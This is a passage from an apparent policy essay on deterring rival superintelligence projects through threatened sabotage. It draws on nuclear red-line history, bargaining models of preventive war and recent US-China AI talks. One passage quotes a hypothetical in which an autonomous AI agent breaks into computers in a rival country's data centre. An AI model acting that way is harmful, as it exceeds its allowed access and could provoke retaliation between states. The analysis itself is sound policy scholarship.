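President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored the sanctions, though Iran was still within the limits. Two weeks later Mike Pompeo, his secretary of state, listed twelve demands, including that Iran stop enriching uranium and withdraw its forces from Syria. The administration complained that the limits would expire and did not cover missiles or Iran's armed allies. Shortly before the withdrawal, Israel had also revealed documents from an Iranian archive to show that Iran had lied about its past weapons work.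 This evidence was new, but it mostly concerned old conduct. The IAEA had already concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003.

For a year Iran stayed within the limits, then began to exceed them in steps. Horschig thinks the restored sanctions caused this. In April 2021 an explosion, which Iran blamed on Israeli saboteurs, cut the power at the Natanz enrichment plant. Within days Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent for the first time. It called this its answer to the sabotage, although it also wanted bargaining power in talks about reviving the agreement. Whichever motive mattered more, Iran responded to the sort of covert attack MAIM relies on by taking a big step closer to a bomb.

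The American red line was still an Iranian nuclear weapon. Brewer and Miller, in *A Redline for Iran?*, quote President Biden's promise that Iran would never get one "on my watch" and his envoy's vaguer warning against getting "too close for comfort". Iran exploited its rivals' red lines most clearly in this period, as it kept accumulating uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. In August 2024 Noronha, in *Blocking the Breakout*, complained that Iran had crept steadily closer to a bomb and urged American policymakers to declare a red line and enforce it.

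American demands changed again when Trump opened talks in April 2025. His envoy, Steve Witkoff, suggested in an interview that Iran could keep enriching to 3.67 per cent, then said the next day that it must stop entirely. Iran's stock of 60 per cent uranium grew from 274.8 kilograms in early February to 408.6 in mid-May, during the talks, according to Israel Hayom's *Iran has enriched uranium for 10 nuclear bombs, continues production* (2025). On 12 June, as Weiss recounts in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (2026), Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Israel began bombing the next day, before inspectors could see the plant, and the United States joined in on 22 June.

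Iran was far over the line Netanyahu drew in 2012, but it had not crossed the one set by Obama and Biden, since American intelligence agencies had said in March that it was not building a weapon. Iran had held back under the agreement, lost much of what it had received in return, and then gone far beyond the old limits while stopping short of a bomb. The strikes therefore cannot count simply as an attack on a state that had held back.

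### After the strikes

Inspectors were at Iranian sites almost daily before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran suspended cooperation after the strikes. That September it agreed to let inspectors back into undamaged sites, but it stopped carrying out the agreement when the United Nations restored sanctions later that month, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*.

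The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a second war. By June Trump was demanding that Iran hand over its enriched uranium to the United States, according to JNS's *IAEA ‘can’t provide any information’ on Tehran’s enriched uranium*. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. In November inspectors still could not say where Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent were. Iran argued that it had no duty to accept full monitoring while American forces might attack it, and Trump suggested that he did not need a deal to end the war.

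Iran also accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. It has an obvious interest in making this accusation, since it has not accounted for nuclear material sufficient for about ten bombs. But The Business Times points out that military action had twice followed IAEA findings within eighteen months, and a government deciding whether to let foreign inspectors into its data centres would have noticed that sequence.

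Iran's experience supports part of Hendrycks and Khoja's argument. Two states attacked a programme that one of them regarded as a threat to its existence, and the damage will take Iran time to repair. But Hendrycks and Khoja also call deterrence "a realistic organic pathway" to transparency, and in Iran the use of force reduced transparency. Iran gave inspectors their widest access under an agreement that offered it something in return, and shut them out after the bombing. China and the United States would negotiate on more equal terms because each can sabotage the other's projects, so either might get a better deal than Iran did.

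### Iraq and Libya

Iraq in 2002 had little left to give up but could not prove it. A Security Council resolution that November gave it a final opportunity to disarm and demanded a full account of its forbidden weapons. Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991 and kept poor records of the destruction. Its declaration of about 12,000 pages left many of the inspectors' questions unanswered, and the American and British governments took the gaps as signs of hidden weapons.

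By early March 2003 Iraq was destroying missiles whose range exceeded the legal limit. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, said that the remaining tasks would take months. Ten days later President George W. Bush gave Saddam Hussein and his sons 48 hours to leave the country. Disarmament would no longer have been enough, and few people expected Saddam to go. After the invasion an American-led team searched for more than a year and found no stockpiles. Saddam was partly responsible for what happened, because he had obstructed inspectors through much of the 1990s. He later told an American interrogator that he had been afraid of looking weak to Iran.

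Libya proved its compliance. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi announced that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and within weeks American aircraft were carrying away centrifuge parts. The United States lifted sanctions, restored diplomatic relations and did not attack Libya for seven years. In February 2011 Libyans rebelled, and Gaddafi's forces attacked them. The Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, NATO aircraft helped the rebels win, and rebel fighters killed Gaddafi that October.

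NATO intervened in Libya for reasons other than the weapons, so the nuclear bargain arguably held. Other governments were less reassured. North Korea's foreign ministry called the bargain a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. A danger from an unrelated quarrel normally raises p and q by about the same amount, so it does not change the decision to comply unless the forbidden weapon would have protected the target from that danger. Nuclear weapons might have kept Libya safe from NATO, although its programme was so primitive in 2003 that it might well have had none by 2011. A state that expected advanced AI to protect it in unrelated disputes would have the same reason to hesitate to comply, even if it fully trusted its rival's promise about AI.

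### Syria and Cuba

Threateners sometimes do leave a compliant target alone. In August 2012 Obama said that moving or using a large quantity of chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line. A year later, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States blamed the Syrian government. Obama prepared to strike, then accepted a Russian proposal that Syria surrender its chemical weapons instead. By June 2014 inspectors had overseen the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

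The United States did not attack Syria's government over chemical weapons for almost three years after that, even though international investigators blamed the government for several chlorine attacks. In April 2017 sarin killed more than eighty people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Three days later American ships fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase the United States said the attack had come from. Surrendering its declared weapons had spared Syria an American attack on this one issue until the United States concluded that it had used sarin again.

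The United States did expand its demands over Cuba, but it soon stopped. After Khrushchev agreed on 28 October 1962 to remove his missiles, Kennedy insisted that he remove the Il-28 bombers too. Khrushchev gave in on 20 November, and Kennedy lifted the naval blockade the same day. Kennedy had made his promise not to invade conditional on inspections, which Fidel Castro refused, so the pledge stayed informal and American aircraft photographed the island instead. Richard Nixon's administration reaffirmed the understanding in 1970, and the United States did not invade Cuba during the rest of the Cold War.

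The pledge covered only invasion. Cuba was safe from American marines, but the CIA went on supporting sabotage and plots to kill Castro for some years. A promise that protected AI projects only from missiles would have the same weakness, since MAIM relies mainly on covert attack.

Obama and Kennedy kept their word, but neither had much wish to attack anyway. Obama was looking for a way out of a strike that Congress seemed likely to reject, and Kennedy feared that an invasion would lead to nuclear war. Both had also demanded the removal of specific weapons, which outsiders could observe. In Iraq, the Bush administration wanted a new government as well as disarmament, so destroying missiles could not satisfy it. Netanyahu wanted Iran's whole weapons programme gone, so Iran could not satisfy him by keeping its stock of enriched uranium under 200 kilograms. If a threatener really objects to a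 rival having advanced AI at all, the rival should expect limits on training runs to tighten however carefully it observes them.

### What the wider record can show

A few famous cases can mislead, so a larger set is useful. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Using statistical tests, they found that states are more likely to attack when they expect the other side to use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively, and that fear of retaliation or international condemnation does little to hold them back.

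Past violence between the two states matters a great deal. In the version of the study published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010), the coefficient for violent conflict is 2.845, nearly three times its standard error of 1.006, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Other researchers reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same figure, which confirms the arithmetic but does not test whether the data or the choice of variables were sound.

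Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved a raid on a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute. The Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking South Africa's programme in the 1970s. All the attacks on states without nuclear weapons had undemocratic targets, although several democracies had considered building a bomb or had built one. Fuhrmann also gives examples of states that held back because of the likely consequences. Indian leaders feared condemnation, and American officials thought the military consequences of striking China or North Korea would be too severe. These examples fit poorly with the statistical finding, though a concern can decide a few cases without showing up as a general pattern.

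Restraint cannot quickly change the two circumstances that best predict an attack. A government cannot undo a past war, and it is unlikely to become a democracy to protect a reactor. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 even though it was under IAEA safeguards and France had supplied it for peaceful purposes only. Iraq may have had other intentions, but following the international rules did not protect the reactor.

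The findings help explain why Israel waited so long to bomb Iran. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack less likely than the press implied, because the two countries had never fought a direct war. They had found only two peacetime raids on nuclear facilities since 1941, on Iraq and Syria, and Israel had already fought several wars with each country. In 2024 Israel and Iran openly attacked each other's territory for the first time, and Israel bombed the nuclear sites the next year. But Iran had also enlarged its stockpile of enriched uranium, so the missile exchanges cannot fully explain the bombing.

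None of this directly measures how much safer restraint makes a state. Like counts of explicit warnings, Fuhrmann and Kreps's data leave out governments that never start a weapons programme because they fear attack. Horschig describes a similar pattern with sanctions, which have deterred states from starting weapons programmes but have not stopped active ones. One would expect this even if sanctions are powerful, because the governments that go ahead despite sanctions are those most willing to endure them.

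Missing cases distort the picture of assurances too. Historians write a lot about Iraq in 2003, but hardly anybody writes about the years when a restrained state was left in peace. The well-known cases therefore probably make promises to restrained states look less reliable than they are, while leaving out governments that never started a nuclear programme makes threats look less effective than they are. Both errors favour pessimism about deterrence. However, a newer dataset in Horschig's *Replication Data for: Turning a Blind Eye*, which covers 1942 to 2023, shows that attacks on nuclear programmes have become more common over time, so it would be rash to expect the past to repeat itself.

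### Revising the lines for AI

Hendrycks and Khoja propose multilateral discussions to "clarify and evolve redlines". Some such process is necessary because a fixed limit on AI would become outdated faster than a limit on uranium. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms double what developers can get from each arithmetical operation every year. After three years, a training run at the proposed treaty limit of 10²⁴ operations would produce what takes eight times as many operations today. To give the same protection, the limit would have to fall to 1.25 × 10²³. A rival that asked for the lower limit would be responding to a real change, much as Israel could have been when Iran installed more centrifuges.

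Lowering the limit need not surprise anyone if both sides agree on the rule beforehand. They could commission a joint estimate of algorithmic progress each year and lower the limit in proportion. Each state would then know roughly what it was agreeing to and could refuse at the start if the total sacrifice was too great. If one side tightens the limit unilaterally, the other has to guess how many more demands are coming, and a government that expects many will refuse the first.

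It also matters whether the new limit covers finished models or only future training runs. If it covers only future runs, a state can comply by not starting any that exceed it. If it also covers finished models, a developer could have to delete a model that was lawful when built. Its government would learn that compliance does not protect it, and would have a reason to build as much as possible, or hide what it builds, before the next review. A state that believed an older model had become dangerous could still ask for its removal, but it should offer something in exchange, as Kennedy did when he lifted the blockade in return for the bombers' removal.

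If a training limit bound American and Chinese developers equally, a government that lowered it merely to hurt its rival would also hurt itself, though the side that is better at getting performance out of small training runs would lose less. By contrast, the United States gave up very little when it demanded in 2018 that Iran stop enriching uranium, because it was not proposing to stop its own enrichment.

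Exact limits can also distract from what the other side intends. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argues that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on setting a red line. He compares them to Cold War debates in which Americans counted missiles and treaty loopholes and paid too little attention to Soviet goals. Talks about AI limits would therefore need to cover what each government plans to do with its systems. Stated plans are easy to fake, so they could supplement a limit on training but could not replace it.

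Even a line that both sides have agreed on lasts only while both have reasons to keep it. The 2015 deal set out how the parties should handle complaints, but Trump left it anyway because Iran had no good way of making him regret it. If the United States or China tightened the terms of an agreement between them, the other could respond by resuming its own large training runs. That works only while resuming is quick. A state that dismantled its data centres to prove its good faith would give up its main protection against the next demand.

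## Fear of a rival's future power: whether any restraint can be enough

A state that demands restraint worries that its rival will hold back only while it is weak. The same problem arises if two sisters and their aunt own a café in equal shares and the aunt is leaving hers to the elder sister, who will then be able to outvote the younger. The elder has always been fair and promises to stay fair, but the younger may still press for a sale now, even at a poor price. Another year of good behaviour would hardly reassure her, because a sister who meant to cheat would also behave well until she had the shares.

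The sisters could sign a contract and go to court if either broke it, but no court can enforce a contract against a great power. A state that is growing stronger therefore can't bind itself to keep its promises once it has more power. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

### Why a rising state's promises fail

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, examines why governments fight even though war is expensive. If two governments could foresee how a war would end, both should prefer to settle on similar terms without fighting. Fearon gives several reasons why they may not, including a shift in power. In his account, a declining state may attack even if it never expects its rival to attack it, because it fears the peace it would have to accept once the rival was stronger.

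Suppose two states dispute something that yields 10 a year for ten years (the numbers in this section's examples are all invented). If they fight now, the declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning everything, and each side would lose 10 from the war itself. Fighting is therefore worth 50 to the declining state and 30 to the rising one, and both would prefer a deal that gave the declining state between 50 and 70. But in a year the declining state's chance of winning will be only 30 per cent. The rising state could then expect 53 from a war over the remaining 90, so it would accept no less in a deal, leaving at most 37 for the declining state. Even if the rising state also gave up all of the first year's 10, the declining state would get only 47, so it does better to fight now for an expected 50.

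If its chance of winning fell only to 40 per cent, it could hope for as much as 56 by waiting, and peace would be possible. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues more generally that bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and so fast that no concession available today can make up for the shift. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Powell for the standard example of how this can happen even when both states have complete information.

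MAIM avoids part of the problem because it requires a state not to build a superintelligence, rather than to promise to use one kindly. A state that keeps complying never gets the power that would make its promises worthless.

However, a state that complies can still shorten the time it would need to build a dangerous system. It can buy chips, train engineers and improve its algorithms, all for ordinary purposes. Suppose it would need a year today, and its rival would need three months to notice and organise sabotage. If a few years of permitted work cut the year to two months, the rival can no longer wait for a violation and still act in time. Iran's extra centrifuges created the same problem for Israel's red line. The threatener then fears what the target could do, and the target can remove that fear only by giving up chips and engineers that it uses for many other things.

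### Power shifts that a government chooses

Much of the earlier theory treated a shift in power as something that happens to states, as when one economy grows faster than another. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that most large, rapid shifts come from military investments, which a government can decide not to make. In their model, if the rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and peace holds. If the investment might go unnoticed, a state may be tempted to complete it in secret, before its rival can stop it. The rival knows this and may attack without firm evidence.

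The larger the shift in power, the better detection has to be. Suppose a secret build-up costs 10, and a state that is caught loses another 30 in the attack that stops it. If success is worth 50, the state is tempted unless the chance of detection is at least 50 per cent. If success is worth 200, the chance has to be about 83 per cent. A threatener that expects superintelligence to be worth a great deal therefore needs to be much better at detecting secret projects than one that expects a modest advantage.

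Debs and Monteiro also conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to launch it against targets that are not arming. They illustrate this with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Suppose a strike harms the attacker by 20 units but prevents 100 units of harm if it succeeds against a state that is secretly arming. If the strike has a 40 per cent chance of success, it is worthwhile only when the attacker is more than 50 per cent sure that the target is arming. With an 80 per cent chance of success, that threshold falls to 25 per cent.

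This model gives MAIM its best theoretical support, but only if rivals can see each other's AI research clearly. The threat of sabotage might then prevent a dangerous project without any sabotage taking place. As long as rivals can't see each other's research clearly, the easy and effective sabotage that MAIM relies on also makes it more tempting to attack on suspicion.

### Warning or striking without notice

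A state that has decided a rival must be stopped must also choose whether to warn it. Suppose a strike brings a loss of 20, and failing to stop the rival brings a further loss of 100. An unannounced strike works 80 per cent of the time, so its expected loss is 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 40. A warned rival can disperse its equipment and guard it better, so a strike works only 40 per cent of the time and the expected loss is 20 + 0.6 × 100 = 80.

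If the rival heeds the warning for good, the threatener loses nothing. In that case, warning has a lower expected loss than striking at once if the chance of restraint, a, satisfies (1 − a) × 80 < 40, so a must exceed 0.5. But suppose that a rival which agrees to hold back secretly reverses its decision 30 per cent of the time and succeeds. The threatener then loses 30 on average when the rival agrees, so the condition becomes 30a + 80(1 − a) < 40, and a must exceed 0.8.

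A more frightened threatener would put a higher figure on failure. The table repeats the calculation for different levels of fear.

| Cost of failing to stop the rival | Expected cost of striking at once | Chance of restraint needed if restraint lasts | Chance needed if 30% of restraint is secretly reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 40% | 57% |
| 100 | 40 | 50% | 80% |
| 200 | 60 | 57% | 100% |
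| 400 | 100 | 62% | No chance is high enough |

Once the feared loss passes 200, the threatener strikes without warning even if it is certain that the rival would agree to hold back. A surprise strike fails 20 per cent of the time, while the rival's restraint fails 30 per cent of the time, and at that level the difference matters more to the threatener than the 20 it spends on the strike.

If inspections cut secret reversals to 10 per cent, restraint would become more reliable than a surprise strike. A warning would then lead to a smaller expected loss than a strike, however much the state feared its rival, so long as the rival was at least 80 per cent likely to heed it. Fear of retaliation would also make restraint more likely to be enough. If it raised the harm a state expected from striking from 20 to 60, the loss at which restraint stops being enough would rise from 200 to 600. The United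 States and China have more reason to fear each other's retaliation than Israel had to fear Syria's when it bombed the Syrian reactor without warning in 2007.

The calculation weighs heavily against warnings because it assumes that a warning gives up surprise. A doctrine announced years ahead gives up much less, since it does not reveal when or how an attack would come, and MAIM's supporters can fairly say that they are proposing a general warning of this kind. The problem arises when a threatener believes that a particular project is close to the line and has to decide whether to tell the rival. A laboratory that learns it is about to be hacked can look for the weakness and repair it.

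### Beliefs that make an attack more likely

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask how likely real governments are to reach this point. The study concerns AGI, which they define as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. They name four variables: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well different preventive measures would work, what downsides those measures would have, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes excessive demands by the rival once it is stronger, which is the fear in Fearon's account.

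After working through three scenarios, they judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but they give no figure. Patell and Guest place this judgement at the low end of expert opinion, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

The risk of preventive attack depends heavily on what leaders believe about AGI. According to passages quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), an attack is most likely if they think AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, leaders may feel they have time to catch up.

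RAND has some evidence on how such beliefs affect advice. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants recommended how the American government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first state to develop it a lasting edge wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players in an exercise risk nothing, and a more aggressive response need not mean an attack. Still, a government that bypasses its usual procedures is less likely to discover that a suspicion is wrong.

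Burdette and Demelash also find that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This makes the leader the more likely attacker, whereas in the usual account of MAIM the state that is behind sabotages the leader. One plausible reason is that the leader would know the technology worked and might have less to fear from retaliation. A state that was behind could then avoid attack by never building an AGI, but it would have to rely on the leader's goodwill for as long as the monopoly lasted. The weaker state would then face the commitment problem, and the leader would have no obvious way to solve it.

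*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a more pessimistic model. Root starts with a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but sabotage is each country's better choice whatever the other does, so both sabotage. He then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when he includes risks that build up for both sides, such as misuse of AI or systems that do not do what their makers intend.

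The sabotage in the first of these games is not a deterrent, because neither state would stop if the other held back. In the terms used earlier, q equals p. This result depends on payoffs that Root assumes. Here, the game describes what MAIM would become if governments found sabotage profitable enough to carry out unprovoked.

### Sudden dominance or gradual gains

Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to put one state far ahead of the rest. They write that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them", a line that Patell and Guest quote.

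If that is right, a government has a very strong motive to threaten any rival that might get there first. But the rival can apply the same sentence to the government making the threat. It has to ask what the threatener will do with its own AI while the rival holds back, and whether a state so afraid of being dominated would keep its promise to leave a capable rival alone. Greater fear therefore makes the threat more credible but makes that promise less credible. In the table, the threatener prefers a warning at a feared loss of 100 if restraint is likely enough, but at 400 it prefers a strike in every case.

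Mazarr doubts that the loss is so large. He expects uneven progress and argues that fields such as biology and strategic decision-making are too complex and too subject to chance for even a very intelligent system to master quickly. Researchers would still have to validate discoveries, and factories would have to make the products. He reports that Chinese experts mostly see a long competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, while American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. In his view, neither government is close to being so afraid that restraint would be useless.

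Fearon reaches a similar conclusion about the military balance in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that AGI will not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a single strike, or build a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test such an attack in the real world, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or keep its systems off the network. If he is right, even a state with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear power, so coming second would be a serious but limited loss.

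These are good reasons for calm, but they may not reassure a government that does not share them. In the same volume, Mueller points out that even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could lead to a preventive attack. Beliefs could also change quickly. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Their scepticism reduces the danger for now, but if they turned out to be wrong, they would have little time to adjust.

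Steady progress can also be fast. This year, for example, the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose both steadily and quickly. A rival watching a rise like that would see no single moment of danger, as Mazarr predicts, but might still conclude that it was running out of time.

### Pledges

Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM that he calls Resilient Equilibrium. It combines mutual commitments not to attack AI projects with better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and resilience, which he considers the most important part. He also wants the United States to show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that it does not seem bent on subjugating others. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to remove the fear, but he regards such promises as a base for further measures.

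Patell and Guest examine a different promise: whether the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the means. They see two main obstacles. First, the consequences that discourage a state from breaking such a promise today may matter little to it once it is overwhelmingly strong. Second, its leaders may change, or may want different things once dominance is within reach. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States benefited.

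The pledge would also have to cover companies. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power, even though a private firm had built it.

Even so, a pledge does not have to be fully convincing to prevent an attack. Patell and Guest observe that a rival may doubt that AI can give anyone such dominance, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would abuse it. Suppose a rival thinks the first is 70 per cent likely, and that each of the others is 70 per cent likely if those before it are true. The chance that all three are true is then about 34 per cent. If a strike would do the rival 20 units of harm and have an 80 per cent chance of averting a loss of 100, attacking is worthwhile when the chance of all three exceeds 25 per cent, so the rival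 attacks. If American assurances lower the probability of abuse from 70 to 50 per cent, the overall chance falls to 24.5 per cent and the rival waits. If the feared loss were 400, the same assurances would have to lower the probability of abuse to below about 13 per cent.

The two kinds of promise support each other. China would have less reason to break a pledge not to sabotage American AI if it did not expect the United States to use that AI to destroy China.

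### Resilience

A state can also make an attack on its data centres less tempting by making the attack less likely to work. Suppose dispersing and protecting the data centres reduces the success rate of a surprise strike from 80 to 50 per cent, while a strike on a warned target still works 40 per cent of the time. Restraint that fails 30 per cent of the time is now more reliable than a surprise strike, which fails half the time. Warning the rival first then carries a lower expected loss than striking by surprise, however large the feared loss, if the rival is at least one-third likely to hold back. Burdette and Demelash recommend the same measures if AGI requires very large data centres, so that development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites.

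Frelinger and Mueller, in the Rideout strategy that RAND published in April 2026, also propose a way to reduce the fear itself. They would have the United States develop the means to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, as well as make its own AI sector harder to disrupt. A state that could cope with coming second would have less need to stop its rivals, which would move it up a row or two in the table.

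Neither plan would help a government that wants AI development to slow down. Frelinger and Mueller say that Rideout is not a way to restrict the pace of progress, and Mazarr wants the United States to keep investing. Well-protected data centres are harder to sabotage whether their owner is holding back or racing, so resilience lowers p as well as q. Someone who thinks the race will end with humanity losing control of its AI systems, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear it may, could accept that resilience prevents wars and still find it inadequate. If one state could leap far ahead, its rivals' countermeasures might not work.

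Resilience also takes time to build, and building it shifts power. A rival considering an attack has most reason to strike before the new defences are finished. In 2012, for example, Israel feared that Iran would move its nuclear programme somewhere bombs could not reach. It would probably be safer for both sides to build resilience gradually, alongside the pledges, than for one side to rush to do it alone.

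### Whether the danger comes from the race

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to most of this that the race creates the danger and MAIM only describes it. The theory of the commitment problem largely supports them. In Fearon's account, a declining state does not need a doctrine to want to attack, and the calculation about warning a rival would be the same if nobody had written about MAIM.

A doctrine can still change how large the danger is and who faces it. Suppose that without one, a state that races has a 30 per cent chance of being attacked and a state that holds back has a 10 per cent chance. If announcing MAIM raised these figures to 70 and 15 per cent, restrained states would be in slightly more danger, but every state would have a much better reason to show restraint. If it raised them to 70 and 50 per cent, restraint would reduce the risk by 20 points, the same as before, and restrained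 states would be in five times as much danger. Hendrycks and Khoja think talks and inspections would produce something like the first result, and they give reasons to hope so, but nobody has tried the approach.

MAIM could also affect what leaders believe. Clark warns that the better advisers convey to governments how powerful AI may become, the more they may encourage the beliefs that lead to preventive attack. The threat of sabotage is credible only if leaders think a rival's superintelligence would endanger their survival, so supporters of MAIM have to spread that view or wait for it to spread. They could answer that governments will adopt the view anyway as AI improves, and that leaders who have already agreed on inspections and an escalation ladder will respond to it better. That seems right if the agreements come first, but at present the warnings about superintelligence are well ahead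 of any agreement on inspections.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In Washington that September, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who thinks a likely reason to use the channel would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. If an American laboratory's agent got into a Chinese data centre by accident, China might take it for sabotage and retaliate, and a quick explanation could prevent that. Triolo adds that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and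 then agree on which ones to pass on.

HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that on 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Afterwards Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

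By 21 November neither government had announced a promise to leave the other's AI projects alone. The agreement on military decisions is not such a promise, since a general could personally order the sabotage of a data centre without breaking it. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the American government restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Export rules are much milder than sabotage, but Chinese officials could reasonably infer from them that the United States objects to Chinese progress in AI generally, not just to an intelligence recursion.

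Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be about as much as the U.S.-China relationship allows for now. He still considers the dialogue useful for building confidence. In Shenzhen, Trump assured Xi there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. But Trump has two years left in office, and his assurance gives Xi little idea of what the next president will do.

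## When a conditional threat becomes a settled intention to strike

Xi may one day have to judge whether an American president would sabotage Chinese AI only if China crossed a line, or was waiting for an excuse. A tenant faces the same question when her landlord writes that he will evict her if she pays late again. He may only want his rent on time. But if he has already promised the flat to his nephew, he will find another reason to evict her even if she pays on time. He would send the same letter in either case, so she has to work out whether paying on time would stop him.

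### Conditional intentions

A landlord who only wants his rent on time has a conditional intention, meaning he intends to act if some condition holds. Cartwright (1990) devoted an article, *Conditional intention*, to the subject, but Ferrero (2009) found in *Conditional Intentions* that philosophers of action had discussed it only occasionally.

Ferrero points out that "If he invites me, I'll go" can mean two things. The speaker may have decided to go if he asks, or she may be predicting that an invitation would persuade her. She has a conditional intention only in the first case, and it requires her to keep the evening free before any invitation arrives. Ludwig (2015), in *What are Conditional Intentions?*, similarly describes a conditional intention as a commitment to a contingency plan, made by someone who does not yet know whether the condition holds but could find out without too much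 trouble.

A bluffer is not committed to striking, because he would not act even if his stated condition were met. A military staff is not committed either when it plans an operation that nobody has decided to carry out. In 1930 the American armed forces had a plan for war with the British Empire that included invading Canada, though no American government intended to do so. Hackers who write malware for a rival's data centre may also be only planning. Or they may be serving a conditional intention, because a government that would sabotage a project only if it met the trigger condition still has to prepare the sabotage beforehand. Preparations are therefore poor evidence that a government has decided to strike whatever its rival does.

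The word "conditional" is also too broad to be reassuring. The legal scholar Gregory Klass raises the worry that all intentions are conditional, since nobody intends to do something regardless of circumstances. In June 1944 the Allies intended to land in Normandy only if the weather allowed, and Eisenhower delayed the landing by a day because of a storm. The condition concerned the weather, so the German garrison could not avoid the attack by complying with it.

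Ferrero separates conditions that make an action possible from conditions that limit when a person would choose to do it. A burglar who will rob a house once its owners go on holiday is only waiting for an opportunity. The owners can protect themselves by staying at home or buying better locks, but not by behaving well. A government that would sabotage a rival's AI project as soon as its hackers found a way in is like the burglar. If the government would sabotage the project only after the rival began fully autonomous research, the rival can avoid sabotage through restraint.

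Ferrero also gives the example of a nurse who intends to change a patient's dressing tomorrow if he is still alive. Killing him tonight would not carry out that intention but only make it moot. Sometimes, though, people hope their intention will become moot. In Mozart's *Don Giovanni*, Masetto intends to beat Giovanni if Giovanni tries to seduce Masetto's fiancée, but would much rather he never tried. A sincere deterrent threat is like Masetto's intention, so the threatener should be pleased when the target holds back.

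### The carjackers

In October 1994, Vernon Lennon and François Holloway were stealing cars in New York. Lennon pointed a revolver at a driver and demanded his car keys. The driver first handed over his house keys, then gave up the car keys when Lennon said he was going to shoot. Lennon later testified that he had not planned to hurt anybody, but would have used the gun on anyone who gave him "a hard time". The federal carjacking law required an "intent to cause death or serious bodily harm", and Holloway argued that an intention to shoot only drivers who resisted did not count.

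The U.S. Supreme Court held by seven votes to two, in *Holloway aka Ali v. United States* (1999), that an intent to kill or harm if necessary to get the car satisfied the intent requirement for carjacking. The majority looked at the carjacker's state of mind when he demanded the car. A bluffer would be guilty of intimidation but would lack the required intent. The Court contrasted the typical carjacker with the rare one who has what this section calls a settled intention to strike, because he means to use violence "regardless of how the driver responds to his threat".

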